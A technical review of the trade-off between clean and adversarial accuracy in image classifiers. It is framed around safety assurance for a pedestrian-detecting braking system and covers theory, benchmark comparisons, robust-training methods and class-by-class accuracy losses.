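Raghunathan and colleagues also found that the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. Their proof covers only linear regression, so this measurement is the main reason to think their explanation also applies to neural networks. For linear regression, they prove that robust self-training, which adds unlabelled data, avoids the increase in clean error.

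A developer can run the same test on a product by training an ordinary and a robust model on a quarter, half and all of the available data. If the accuracy gap between them narrows steadily, more data may close much of it. If it levels off above zero, the result would better fit Kumano's theorem, under which part of the loss remains however much data the developer collects.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove a "No Free Robustness" theorem about how much data a robust model can need. For any number n of training examples, there is a family of two-class tasks that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. A simple learning method finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy on every task in the family. But the robust accuracy of any learning method, averaged over the family, is below 51%, barely better than guessing.

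For a million training examples, the construction needs only 27 features. The first 26 are each +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of the 67 million possible patterns. The last feature equals the label times a tiny number δ. A classifier trained in the ordinary way can use the sign of that feature and never make a mistake. An attacker allowed a perturbation of size δ can set the feature to zero, so a robust classifier has to apply the rule to the other 26.

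A million training examples give the labels of at most 1.5% of the patterns. For any other pattern, half of all possible rules give one label and half give the other, so the learner can do no better than chance. Its average robust accuracy is therefore at most about 50.7%. A classifier that applied the correct rule would be right every time, since it could round the 26 large features back to +1 or −1 after any small change.

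The theorem doesn't show that detecting pedestrians is this hard, because the rule in this construction is arbitrary, whereas pictures of pedestrians have a lot in common. Prach and Lampert looked for a milder version of the same problem in CIFAR-10. They removed the first 512 of the 3,072 principal components, which are directions in the data ordered by how much the images vary along them. Only about 2% of the variation remained, but an ordinary network trained on what was left still reached about 85% test accuracy.

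They then kept the 16 strongest components and all those after the 512th. An ordinary network reached 86% accuracy on this data, while a network designed for provable robustness reached 35% robust accuracy. Much of the information that helps on ordinary images thus lies in directions that a small change can overwrite. On the full images, doubling the training set raised the proven robust accuracy by about five percentage points, for ℓ2 perturbations of up to 36/255. Kumano finds that transformers also need more data for robust prediction. To come within a fixed margin of the lowest possible error, the model needs one labelled example in its input for clean prediction, but a number proportional to the square root of the dimension for robust prediction.

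Two proofs from 2026 appear to contradict "No Free Robustness". In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) compare the learner's robust error with that of the best rule in a given class. They prove that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning of the same class, up to a constant factor. Their bound depends on the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. In *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, Montasser (2026) proves the same bound for classes that contain a perfectly robust rule.

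The results agree once we account for the class of rules. In Prach and Lampert's example, the ordinary learner needs only one rule, which uses the last feature. The robust learner has to choose among all possible rules for the other 26 features, a class with a VC dimension of 67 million. Robustness requires little extra data for a fixed class, but an attacker can force the developer to use a much richer class.

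A single training run that minimises the worst-case error on the training set can fail even for a class with a VC dimension of 1. Both 2026 proofs therefore use a majority vote of classifiers trained on many random samples of the data. Montasser shows that for some classes with a VC dimension of 10, any method built on such training runs needs at least 2,047 of them to succeed. One failed attempt at adversarial training is thus poor evidence that no robust classifier exists.

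Computation can also be an obstacle. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes tasks in which enough examples would identify a robust classifier, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm can find it. Statistical-query algorithms are a broad class of algorithms that learn from averages over the data rather than from individual examples.

### Which assumptions fit the road

The theorems of Tsipras and Yang do not conflict, because they make different assumptions about the data. In the Tsipras construction, the weak features follow normal distributions, which extend without limit, so the two classes overlap and no distance r separates them. The Tsipras theorem also requires a perturbation budget large enough to reverse the weak features, while the Yang theorem requires one smaller than half the gap between the classes. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff between accuracy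 and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification, but this follows only if the collected images represent all those that can occur.

CIFAR-10 resembles both constructions. Its collected images are separated by class, so a robust classifier for them exists. It also has faint directions that ordinary training can use but an attacker can overwrite, so robust training has to learn from the harder part of the data. The drop in clean accuracy may therefore come from too little data, although no theorem implies that the drop is unavoidable for those images.

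Whether a robust classifier can exist also depends on how widely the data are spread. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that for data on a high-dimensional sphere, even an accurate classifier can have many inputs close to one it misclassifies. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated, with most of its probability in a small part of the input space. Road pictures probably meet this condition, since they fill very little of the space of possible pixel values. Concentration does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two concentrated classes can still overlap.

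Raghunathan and colleagues, like Prach and Lampert, offer human vision as evidence that an accurate and robust classifier exists. This argument is reasonable for detecting a pedestrian close to the car in daylight, but much weaker at night or in fog, when people also miss pedestrians.

Fog brings the classes closer together. A uniform fog that blends every pixel with the same grey and removes 70% of the contrast reduces the distance between any two pictures by 70% as well. CIFAR-10's smallest gap would shrink from 0.212 to 0.064, just above the required 0.062, and slightly thicker fog would bring it below that threshold. In dense fog, a road with a distant person and an empty road can produce the same picture, so no classifier can label both correctly, even without an attacker. Morris and colleagues assume something closer to this gradual change between classes, but their theorem only shows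 that the robust boundary stays near the Bayes boundary, and even the Bayes classifier misses people in such pictures.

For distant pedestrians, whether the classes are separated depends on the norm. Suppose a person covers four pixels and differs from the road by 0.1 in each of the three colour values. Pictures with and without the person are 0.1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, which is more than twice the budget of 8/255, so they are separated. In the ℓ2 norm they are about 0.35 apart, so an attacker with the common budget of 0.5 can erase the person completely.

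An assessor can repeat the distance measurements on road pictures, using the norm and budget in the security claim, and report the results separately for each range and level of fog. If two pictures with different labels are less than 2ε apart, an attacker can alter either one into the picture halfway between them. Any classifier gives that picture a single label, so it must be wrong for at least one of them. If such pairs are common in some condition, the manufacturer has to justify a smaller budget, exclude that condition from the car's area of use or rely on another sensor. If the assessor finds none, a robust classifier exists for the collected pictures, and the developer has reason to try more data or a different training method before accepting a loss of clean accuracy.

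## Benchmark measurements of the accuracy cost and of methods that reduce it

Researchers have measured on image benchmarks how much clean accuracy a developer loses in practice by making a model robust, and how much of it more data and better training can recover. The theorems do not settle either question. Most papers on robust models give the clean accuracy of the robust model but not that of a similar ordinary model, so a reader can't tell whether a figure of 84% means a loss of 2 points or 10.

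### The gap between published models

VanillaBench (Bunzel, July 2026) compares all 186 robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary models in four test settings. RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that most researchers now use. CIFAR-100 has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The gaps below are in percentage points.

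| Test setting | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to ordinary models of matched architecture | Same, exact matches only | Mean gap to the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) | 29.5 |
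| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) | 17.9 |

The matched figures give the best estimate of the accuracy drop because they compare networks with the same or a similar architecture (arrangement of layers). On CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm, robust models average about 125 mistakes per 1,000 ordinary images, while their matched ordinary models average about 50. The gap between robust models and the best ordinary model is larger because it also includes progress in architecture and training unrelated to robustness.

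For 94 of the 184 matched robust models, Bunzel found no published ordinary result for the exact architecture and used a related one as a proxy. For example, the proxy for WideResNet-70-16, a very large network that many robust models use, is the smaller WideResNet-40-8. Including the proxies makes little difference to the mean accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 but raises it from 14.0 to 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, where at least one proxy looks wrong. VanillaBench puts the most robust CIFAR-100 model, which has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, 20.21 points below its proxy. That implies an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%, which is the figure for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. The ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The 17.5-point mean is therefore probably too high, and 14.0 is the safer figure, although it comes from only ten models.

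Even the exact matches are not a controlled experiment, because different groups trained the ordinary and robust models with different data, training times and settings. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used additional training data, which probably raised their clean accuracy and narrowed the gap. For ImageNet, Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from an older training recipe, although a better one exists for the same architectures, which also makes the gap look smaller. The averages also include weak early models, one with a clean accuracy of only about 45% on CIFAR-10. An assessor who quotes VanillaBench should use its tables, because some figure captions contradict them. For example, one caption gives 64% as the highest clean accuracy of any robust CIFAR-10 model, which is well below the average in the table.

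The ten most robust models in each setting are more informative, because a developer would start from the strongest models. Here the ordinary models are those trained without extra data.

| Test setting | Mean clean accuracy of the ten most robust models | Mean gap to the median ordinary model | Mean gap to the best ordinary model | Most robust model: clean / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
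| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.7% | 5.1 | 5.9 | 93.6% / 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 93.8% | 4.9 | 5.7 | 95.5% / 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 74.9% | 15.1 | 21.2 | 75.1% / 44.8% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 77.9% | 4.6 | 13.1 | 78.8% / 62.1% |

The models in the last column still led RobustBench in July 2026, but its newest entry dates from 2024, so better models may exist elsewhere.

In all four settings, the ten most robust models have a higher mean clean accuracy than the full set. This doesn't show that models can become robust without losing clean accuracy, because the leading models are also larger and trained on more data, which improves both clean and robust accuracy. An ordinary model with the same size and training data might improve as well, and only a comparison with that model would reveal the accuracy drop. For example, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the ℓ2 norm has a clean accuracy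 0.17 points higher than its matched ordinary model, but that match is the much smaller WideResNet-40-8.

### The same network before and after

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) comes closer to a controlled experiment because it compares the same pretrained image transformers (ViT-B, ViT-S and Swin-B) with and without adversarial training. The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255, and AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of every model trained without adversarial training to zero.

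| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, robust | Accuracy drop | Robust accuracy gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | 96.3% | 85.0% | 11.2 | 41.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-S | 94.5% | 83.1% | 11.4 | 40.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Swin-B | 87.3% | 72.0% | 15.3 | 35.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B | 86.1% | 64.1% | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ViT-B | 80.9% | 58.8% | 22.1 | 14.9 |

These drops are larger than the average gaps in VanillaBench, probably in part because the training was smaller in scale. Each run used a single graphics card and no additional images, whereas the leading CIFAR-10 models were trained on hundreds of millions of generated images. A company that adversarially trains its own network on a modest budget should expect drops closer to those in this table than to those on the leaderboard.

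On Tiny ImageNet, the model lost more percentage points of clean accuracy than it gained in robust accuracy, and its errors on ordinary images more than doubled.

### Weighting the two kinds of error

TRADES, the training loss with an adjustable balance, comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

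$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. In the braking example, the ordinary model's robust error of 95% consists of 2% natural error and 93% boundary error. The robust model's 35% consists of 5% natural error and 30% boundary error. Adversarial training increased natural error by 3 percentage points and reduced boundary error by 63.

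The model that minimises natural error, which is one part of robust error, may not minimise the total. For example, suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between two classes at intervals of length ε. The Bayes classifier labels every input correctly, so its natural error is zero. But every input is within ε of a change in label, so an attacker who can shift inputs by up to ε can always fool it, and its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on half the inputs, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is 50%.

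TRADES turns the split into a training goal. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the model outputs a score f(x) whose sign is its answer:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\phi\big(f(x)\,y\big)}_{\text{right answer}}+\underbrace{\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big)}_{\text{same answer after an attack}}\Big]$$

The loss φ (phi) is small when the product inside it is large and positive. The first term is small if the score agrees with the label, and the second is small if the score keeps its sign when an attacker changes x to x′. The number λ (lambda) sets the balance between the two terms. In the example of switching labels, a very large λ leads to the Bayes classifier, and a very small λ leads to the classifier that always gives the same answer. Later papers usually replace λ with a weight β (beta) on the second term, so a higher β favours robustness.

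Under attacks with full knowledge of the model, Zhang and colleagues' TRADES method reached a robust accuracy of about 57%, compared with at most 47% for the earlier defences they tested. For the ViT-B network on CIFAR-10, TRADES gave 86.2% clean and 41.4% robust accuracy, both slightly higher than with the standard adversarial training in the table above. MART, a loss that gives misclassified images more weight, reached 44.7% robust accuracy, but clean accuracy fell to 75.9%.

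For an assurance case, λ or β is therefore a design parameter that affects safety, and the developer has to record and justify its value.

A fixed weight may also waste some accuracy. Each loss has a gradient, which gives the direction to change the model's parameters. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* that the gradients of the ordinary and adversarial losses conflict, so a step that reduces one loss can increase the other. The conflict grows with the perturbation budget. Their method adjusts the balance between the losses to the size of the conflict, and they report a better trade-off than with a fixed average. If the conflict behaves the same way on road images, a security team that asks for a larger budget than it needs makes the safety team's problem harder.

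### More data, real or generated

The second term of TRADES compares two outputs of the model and never uses the correct label, so training can also use unlabelled images. Robust self-training, which Raghunathan and colleagues analysed for linear regression, uses such images. A developer first trains an ordinary model on the labelled images, uses it to label a larger unlabelled collection, and then runs adversarial training on both sets. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) analyses two normally distributed classes with d features, where robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning, and proves that a number of unlabelled examples proportional to √d can close the gap.

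The method suits the braking classifier because a car maker can collect unlabelled road film cheaply. But if the ordinary model misses a pedestrian in that film, the picture enters the training set labelled "no person ahead", and adversarial training teaches the robust model to give that answer for every allowed change to the picture. The safety team would have to check a sample of the automatic labels, especially for the distant and poorly lit people whom the ordinary model is most likely to miss.

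Developers can also generate images. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far this could go on CIFAR-10. They trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million images from seven image generators of different quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss. With generated images as good as real ones, the formula is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

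where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from the training runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large they become. L combines the ordinary and adversarial losses, as in TRADES.

According to the formulas, the previous best model, with 267 million weights, was too large for the computation used to train it. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same computation, reached 93.1% clean accuracy and 71.6% robust accuracy, about one point above the larger model's robust accuracy. A much larger run, on 500 million images, raised these to 93.7% and 73.7%. More data and computation improved robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy, which fits Raghunathan's explanation that part of the drop in clean accuracy comes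 from too little data.

Another network trained only on generated images still reached 93.3% clean and 71.7% robust accuracy on real ones. For a braking system, generated images would help only in conditions the generator can depict, so a generator trained on daytime footage can't supply the missing night scenes.

Bartoldson and colleagues also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the most powerful graphics processors of the time. Their estimate of human performance, also about 90%, comes from their labelling study and assumes that people would have correctly classified all 7,371 altered images that the model got right. The attacks also targeted the model rather than people, so the agreement between the two 90% figures may be partly luck.

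The prediction extends the curve far beyond any of the study's runs, and the curve covers only one family of networks and one training method. A better architecture or method would change the curve. The current leader on CIFAR-10 has the same architecture as the study's best model, and its robust accuracy is only 1.6 points higher. But it also dates from 2024, so it provides little evidence about whether progress has slowed since then.

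### Mixing an accurate and a robust classifier

All the methods so far look for one set of weights that does both jobs. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, keep two trained networks and combine their outputs. For each class i, the mixture computes

$$(1-\alpha)\,p_i^{\text{accurate}}(x)+\alpha\,p_i^{\text{robust}}(x)$$

where each p is the probability that one of the classifiers gives to the class, and α (alpha) is a number between 0.5 and 1. The mixture chooses the class with the highest total.

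Bai and colleagues set the accurate classifier to give its chosen class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. The robust classifier can then overrule it only by being confident enough. If the accurate classifier chooses class a and the robust one chooses class b, the mixture chooses b when

$$p_b^{\text{robust}}-p_a^{\text{robust}}\;>\;\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

With α = 0.6, the difference has to exceed 0.67. Suppose the accurate classifier predicts "no person ahead" and the robust one gives "person ahead" a probability of 0.9. The difference is 0.8, so the car brakes. If the robust classifier gives it a probability of only 0.7, the difference is 0.4 and the car drives on. Below α = 0.5, the required difference would be greater than 1, so the robust classifier could never override the accurate one.

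The method works because robust classifiers tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. On ordinary images, the robust classifier usually has low confidence when it makes a mistake, so the accurate classifier can correct it. Under attack, the accurate classifier is usually wrong, but the robust one is often confident enough to outweigh it. MixedNUTS widens this difference in confidence with a transformation that has three adjustable parameters, and neither network needs further training.

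On CIFAR-100, the mixture had a clean accuracy of 83.1%, 7.9 points above the best single robust model at the time, and a robust accuracy of 41.8%, only 0.9 points below that model's. Among the robust models in VanillaBench for CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm, MixedNUTS comes closest to the best ordinary accuracy, at 4.3 points below it. Some of this advantage may come from a stronger ordinary network. On ImageNet, for example, the accurate classifier could benefit from pretraining on a much larger image collection.

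A standard attack can fail on such a mixture even when the model is easy to fool. Many attacks work by following small changes in the output, and a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1 doesn't produce any. Bai and colleagues designed their attacks to get around this, and an assessor should ask any developer who submits a mixture to test it with attacks that do the same.

A car maker could change the operating point by adjusting α without retraining, but this could easily invalidate the evidence, so the assurance case would have to fix both sets of weights, the transformation and α. Running two networks also takes more computing time, which could delay braking. The rule for combining the networks is also open to question for this hazard, because a high-confidence "no person ahead" from the easily fooled network can override a low-confidence warning from the robust one. Braking whenever either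 network detects a person would reduce missed detections, but an attacker could then cause a false alarm by fooling only one network.

### Training methods from 2025 and 2026

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) combine weights instead of outputs in *Generalist++*. They train two copies of a network, one on ordinary images and one on altered images, and keep a running average of their weights. After 75 of the 120 passes through the data, they start copying the average back into both networks at regular intervals to keep them from drifting too far apart. The final model is the average, so it is no larger than a single network.

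*Robust Alignment* bases its training method, RAAT, on an experiment with images near the decision boundary. Wang and colleagues selected the training images that an attacker could make the model misclassify with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Changing how strongly they altered these images during training affected clean accuracy but had almost no effect on robust accuracy. RAAT therefore alters them less. It also rewards the model for giving consistent answers when two altered versions of an image are blended.

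SAFT, from the sparse fine-tuning study, changes only the weights that matter most for the adversarial loss, which are about 5% of the weights in the layers it searches. Its main purpose is to save memory. In the table, "before" refers to standard adversarial training of the same network, and each cell lists clean accuracy first, then robust accuracy.

| Method | Dataset and network | Before | After |
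|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.3% / 44.4% | 89.1% / 46.1% |
| Generalist | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-32-10 | 87.3% / 46.1% | 91.0% / 52.9% |
| Generalist | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.0% / 35.0% | 65.5% / 35.9% |
| RAAT | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.9% / 46.7% | 83.7% / 47.9% |
| RAAT | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5% / 51.0% | 87.5% / 51.8% |
| RAAT | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.6% / 25.0% | 58.5% / 25.7% |
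| SAFT | CIFAR-10, ViT-B | 85.0% / 41.2% | 82.6% / 41.6% |

Generalist recovers the most clean accuracy. VanillaBench lists an ordinary ResNet-18 at 93.0% on CIFAR-10, so Generalist closes more than half of the clean-accuracy gap for that network, leaving about 4 points. On ImageNet, which is closer to road images in size and variety, Generalist gains only 1.5 points. RAAT's gains are mostly about one point or less.

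The "before" column also shows how much a baseline can vary. Two groups trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with standard adversarial training, and their results differ by 1.4 points in clean accuracy and 2.4 in robust accuracy. Both differences are larger than RAAT's improvement on that network. TRADES varies even more, from 87.9% clean and 40.3% robust accuracy in the Generalist comparison, where β was 1, to 79.7% and 47.6% in the RAAT comparison. An assessor who sees a claim that a new method beats TRADES should ask which β the comparison used, because β sets the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

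RAAT trains on images near the decision boundary with a smaller perturbation budget than the security claim covers. In road pictures, these images probably include many distant or dimly lit pedestrians. Overall robust accuracy might hide a weakness there, so the developer should measure it separately for those pictures. SAFT changed only 3.6% of the weights in ViT-B, yet clean accuracy fell from 96.3% to 82.6%. A developer therefore can't argue in an assurance case that old test results still apply just because an update left most of the weights unchanged.

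### From benchmark accuracy to a failure rate

Even the best of these accuracies fall far short of what a safety standard requires of a braking system. One survey estimated this shortfall for other defences, such as adding noise to the training images, reducing their colour precision and rounding the model's outputs. The researchers tested hundreds of combinations of defences and attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Every defence lowered clean accuracy, and none helped against all the attacks. The researchers assumed a limit of one life-threatening failure per billion seconds. Their most favourable estimate, on unaltered images, was about one per 10,000 seconds, which is 100,000 times the limit.

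That multiple is not reliable. The researchers divided the number of mistakes by the computer's processing time, so a faster computer would raise the failure rate even if accuracy stayed the same. They also tried each attack on only 100 images. But simple arithmetic leads to the same conclusion. A classifier that is right 99.9% of the time and labels ten pictures a second makes a mistake every 100 seconds on average. A safety claim can't rest on such a classifier without another safeguard, such as the radar check.

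One surveyed defence withheld an answer whenever the model's confidence was low. It had the best accuracy because the researchers excluded unanswered images from the calculation. In an automatic braking system, an unanswered image of a pedestrian is a missed detection unless the car slows down whenever the classifier's confidence is low.

### What an assessor can take from the benchmarks

A benchmark result isn't evidence of the braking classifier's error rate. The mean matched gap in VanillaBench ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 points across four settings that all involve photographs, so there is little reason to expect any of these gaps to hold for a fifth task. The braking classifier has only two classes, which may make its task easier than sorting 1,000 kinds of object, but it must also handle darkness, rain and people who take up only a few pixels in the image.

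The size of the test set also limits how precisely accuracy can be measured. With 10,000 test images, a measured accuracy of 93.6% has a margin of error of about half a percentage point. Even a model that made no mistakes on 10,000 independent images could have a true error rate of up to 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. To support an error rate below one in a million, the safety team would need about 3 million independent images without an error.

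Benchmarks are more useful earlier, when the manufacturer sets requirements. If the ordinary model exceeds the minimum clean accuracy by only one percentage point, the manufacturer should assume that adversarial training will invalidate the safety claim until a test shows otherwise, because almost every comparison above shows a larger drop. An assessor can also use the benchmarks to decide which alternatives to ask about when a developer calls the loss unavoidable, since additional data, a different β and mixing have reduced it elsewhere.

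The evidence for the safety claim itself has to come from the developer's own comparison of an ordinary and a robust model, trained with the same architecture, road pictures and amount of tuning. The developer should repeat each training run several times to measure the variation. Both models should then classify the same test pictures, so that the developer can count the mistakes that only one of them makes. With the invented accuracies of 98% and 95%, the ordinary model makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 pictures and the robust model makes 500. If they share 100 of these, the robust model corrects 100 old mistakes and makes 400 new ones. The 3-point drop in accuracy reflects only the net increase of 300 mistakes, but the safety team has to look at all 400 new ones to find out how many are missed pedestrians.

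## Class-by-class measurements of the accuracy cost

Clean accuracy doesn't show how many of the robust model's 400 new mistakes are missed people. Since 2020, researchers have measured the accuracy drop for each class, mostly on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in each of its ten classes. Differences between the classes therefore can't come from some being rarer in training.

### The first measurements

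In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same 18-layer network with and without adversarial training at a budget of 8/255. The table shows the two classes with the highest and the two with the lowest error under ordinary training.

| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary model | Clean accuracy, robust model | Accuracy drop | Robust accuracy, robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
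| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 23.5 | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 16.9 | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 2.9 | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 4.3 | 65.7% |

The attack reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to zero in every class, so the last column also shows the gain in robust accuracy from adversarial training. For cars, this training lowered clean accuracy by 4 points and raised robust accuracy by 66. For cats, it lowered clean accuracy by 24 points and raised robust accuracy by 17. Over all ten classes, the robust model had a clean accuracy of 84.5% and a robust accuracy of 43.6%, but these averages don't reflect its performance on either cats or cars. Xu and colleagues saw similar patterns with a larger network, images of house numbers, and ℓ2 attacks.

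The error rate roughly tripled for both classes, from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars and from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats. For a hazard, the number of extra errors matters more than the ratio, and a class that starts with many errors gets most of the extra ones. An assessor can therefore get an early warning by checking whether the ordinary model's error rate on people is already above average.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) independently found the same effect in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*. Their ordinary model had an average clean accuracy of 92.9%, and its worst class was about 9 percentage points lower. Their robust model averaged 78.9%, and its worst class was about 30 points lower. They attribute the pattern to the data because mostly the same classes did badly whichever architecture or optimiser they used.

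However, classes with equal clean accuracy can differ in robustness. *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) gives an example with three classes that a model classifies about equally well, but one lies much closer to the decision boundary and is therefore easier to attack.

### Why hard classes lose more

Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with two classes, one more varied than the other. Each input is a single number. The compact class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the varied class has mean +2 and standard deviation 2. The classifier assigns every input above a boundary to the varied class.

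An attacker with a budget of 1 can move every input one step towards the other class. The best robust boundary is therefore the one that an ordinary classifier would choose if the means were −1 and +1. With the classes this close, the compact class has more members near the old boundary than the varied class does, because its members crowd together. Moving the boundary away from them prevents more errors than it causes. On unaltered inputs, the error rates are:

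| | Boundary | Compact class | Varied class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | −0.34 | 4.9% | 12.1% | 8.5% |
| Robust classifier | 0.24 | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.1% |

The average error rises by only 1.6 points, but accuracy falls by 6.8 points on the varied class and rises by 3.6 on the compact class. Xu and colleagues prove that the boundary always shifts this way for linear classifiers on data of this kind. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, found that the ImageNet classes with the lowest accuracy are also the ones whose features vary most inside the network, which gives the assumption about variation some support on real images.

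Closeness between classes also matters. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (Zhi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) mapped the features an ordinary network computes for CIFAR-10. Cats lay near dogs, birds and deer and far from cars and trucks, and a robust network under attack mostly confused the animals with one another. For the brake, close neighbours of "person ahead" might be pictures of statues, shop-window dummies or people on posters.

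Difficulty also varies between images of one class. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked CIFAR-10's training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. They trained one network on the 10,000 easiest images and another on the 10,000 hardest. With ordinary training, both reached about 78% clean accuracy on the test set. With adversarial training at 8/255, the network trained on easy images reached 61.6% and the one trained on hard images reached only 19.9% (guessing would give 10%).

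A robust network can fit hard images by memorising them. After adversarial training on the full dataset, a network classified the 5,000 hardest images perfectly even under attack, but a network trained without those images got none of them right. Good results on the distant pedestrians in the training set are therefore weak evidence of how well the network will classify new ones.

### Disparity from ordinary training

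Some of the disparity in accuracy between a robust model's classes does not come from adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues report that an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies its best ImageNet class with 100% accuracy and its worst with 16%. An assessor needs class-level results for both the robust model and an ordinary one to find out how much disparity adversarial training adds.

The class-by-class measurements come from two studies. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, and Amerehi and Healy (2025) used ImageNet in *Narrowing Class-wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of clean accuracy between classes, in percentage points.

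| Dataset and network | Mean clean accuracy: ordinary / robust | Spread between classes: ordinary / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.6% / 84.0% | 3.3 / 9.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 75.2% / 57.2% | 11.7 / 16.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 79.1% / 67.8% | 15.7 / 17.8 |

Adversarial training tripled the spread in accuracy between classes on CIFAR-10 but increased it by only about an eighth on ImageNet, where the ordinary model was already very uneven. Adversarial training therefore adds less unevenness on harder tasks than the CIFAR-10 results suggest. If a braking system's robust model misses too many people and the ordinary model was nearly as bad, going back to ordinary training won't fix the problem.

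### Remedies and what the other classes lose

The simplest remedy is to give errors on one class more weight in training. Benz and colleagues tried this with cats, the weakest class for an ordinary CIFAR-10 model. Multiplying the weight by 20 raised accuracy on cats from 83.7% to 84.6% and lowered the average for the other nine classes by about 4 points. Multiplying it by 50 raised accuracy on cats to 93.1% but lowered the other classes' average by about 15 points. In a braking system with two classes, the equivalent loss would be more false alarms.

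Zhi and colleagues set the weights automatically with a method called CODAT. Standard adversarial training minimises the average loss, while CODAT adds a penalty for differences between classes:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\operatorname{mean}_k(R_k)+\sqrt{\eta\,\operatorname{Var}_k(R_k)}$$

Here R_k is the average loss under attack for class k, and η sets the strength of the penalty. In effect, a class gets more weight the further its loss is above the average.

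Zhao and colleagues change the labels instead. A soft label spreads some probability over the wrong classes, for example 80% on "cat" and 20% shared among the rest. They first trained a ResNet-18 with equally soft labels for all classes, then with sharper labels for hard classes and softer ones for easy classes. Robust accuracy on the two hardest classes rose from 24% to 30% and from 31% to 39%, with almost no change in the average. Their full method, ABSLD, takes soft labels from a larger robust network, the teacher, and sharpens them for the classes where the new network does worst. The fairest comparison is with RSLAD, an earlier method that also uses a teacher.

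| Method (CIFAR-10, ResNet-18) | Clean accuracy: average / worst class | Robust accuracy: average / worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.8% / 65.4% | 47.0% / 18.8% |
| CODAT | 80.6% / 66.4% | 46.6% / 32.3% |
| RSLAD | 82.9% / 66.3% | 51.3% / 25.5% |
| ABSLD | 83.0% / 68.1% | 50.3% / 31.0% |

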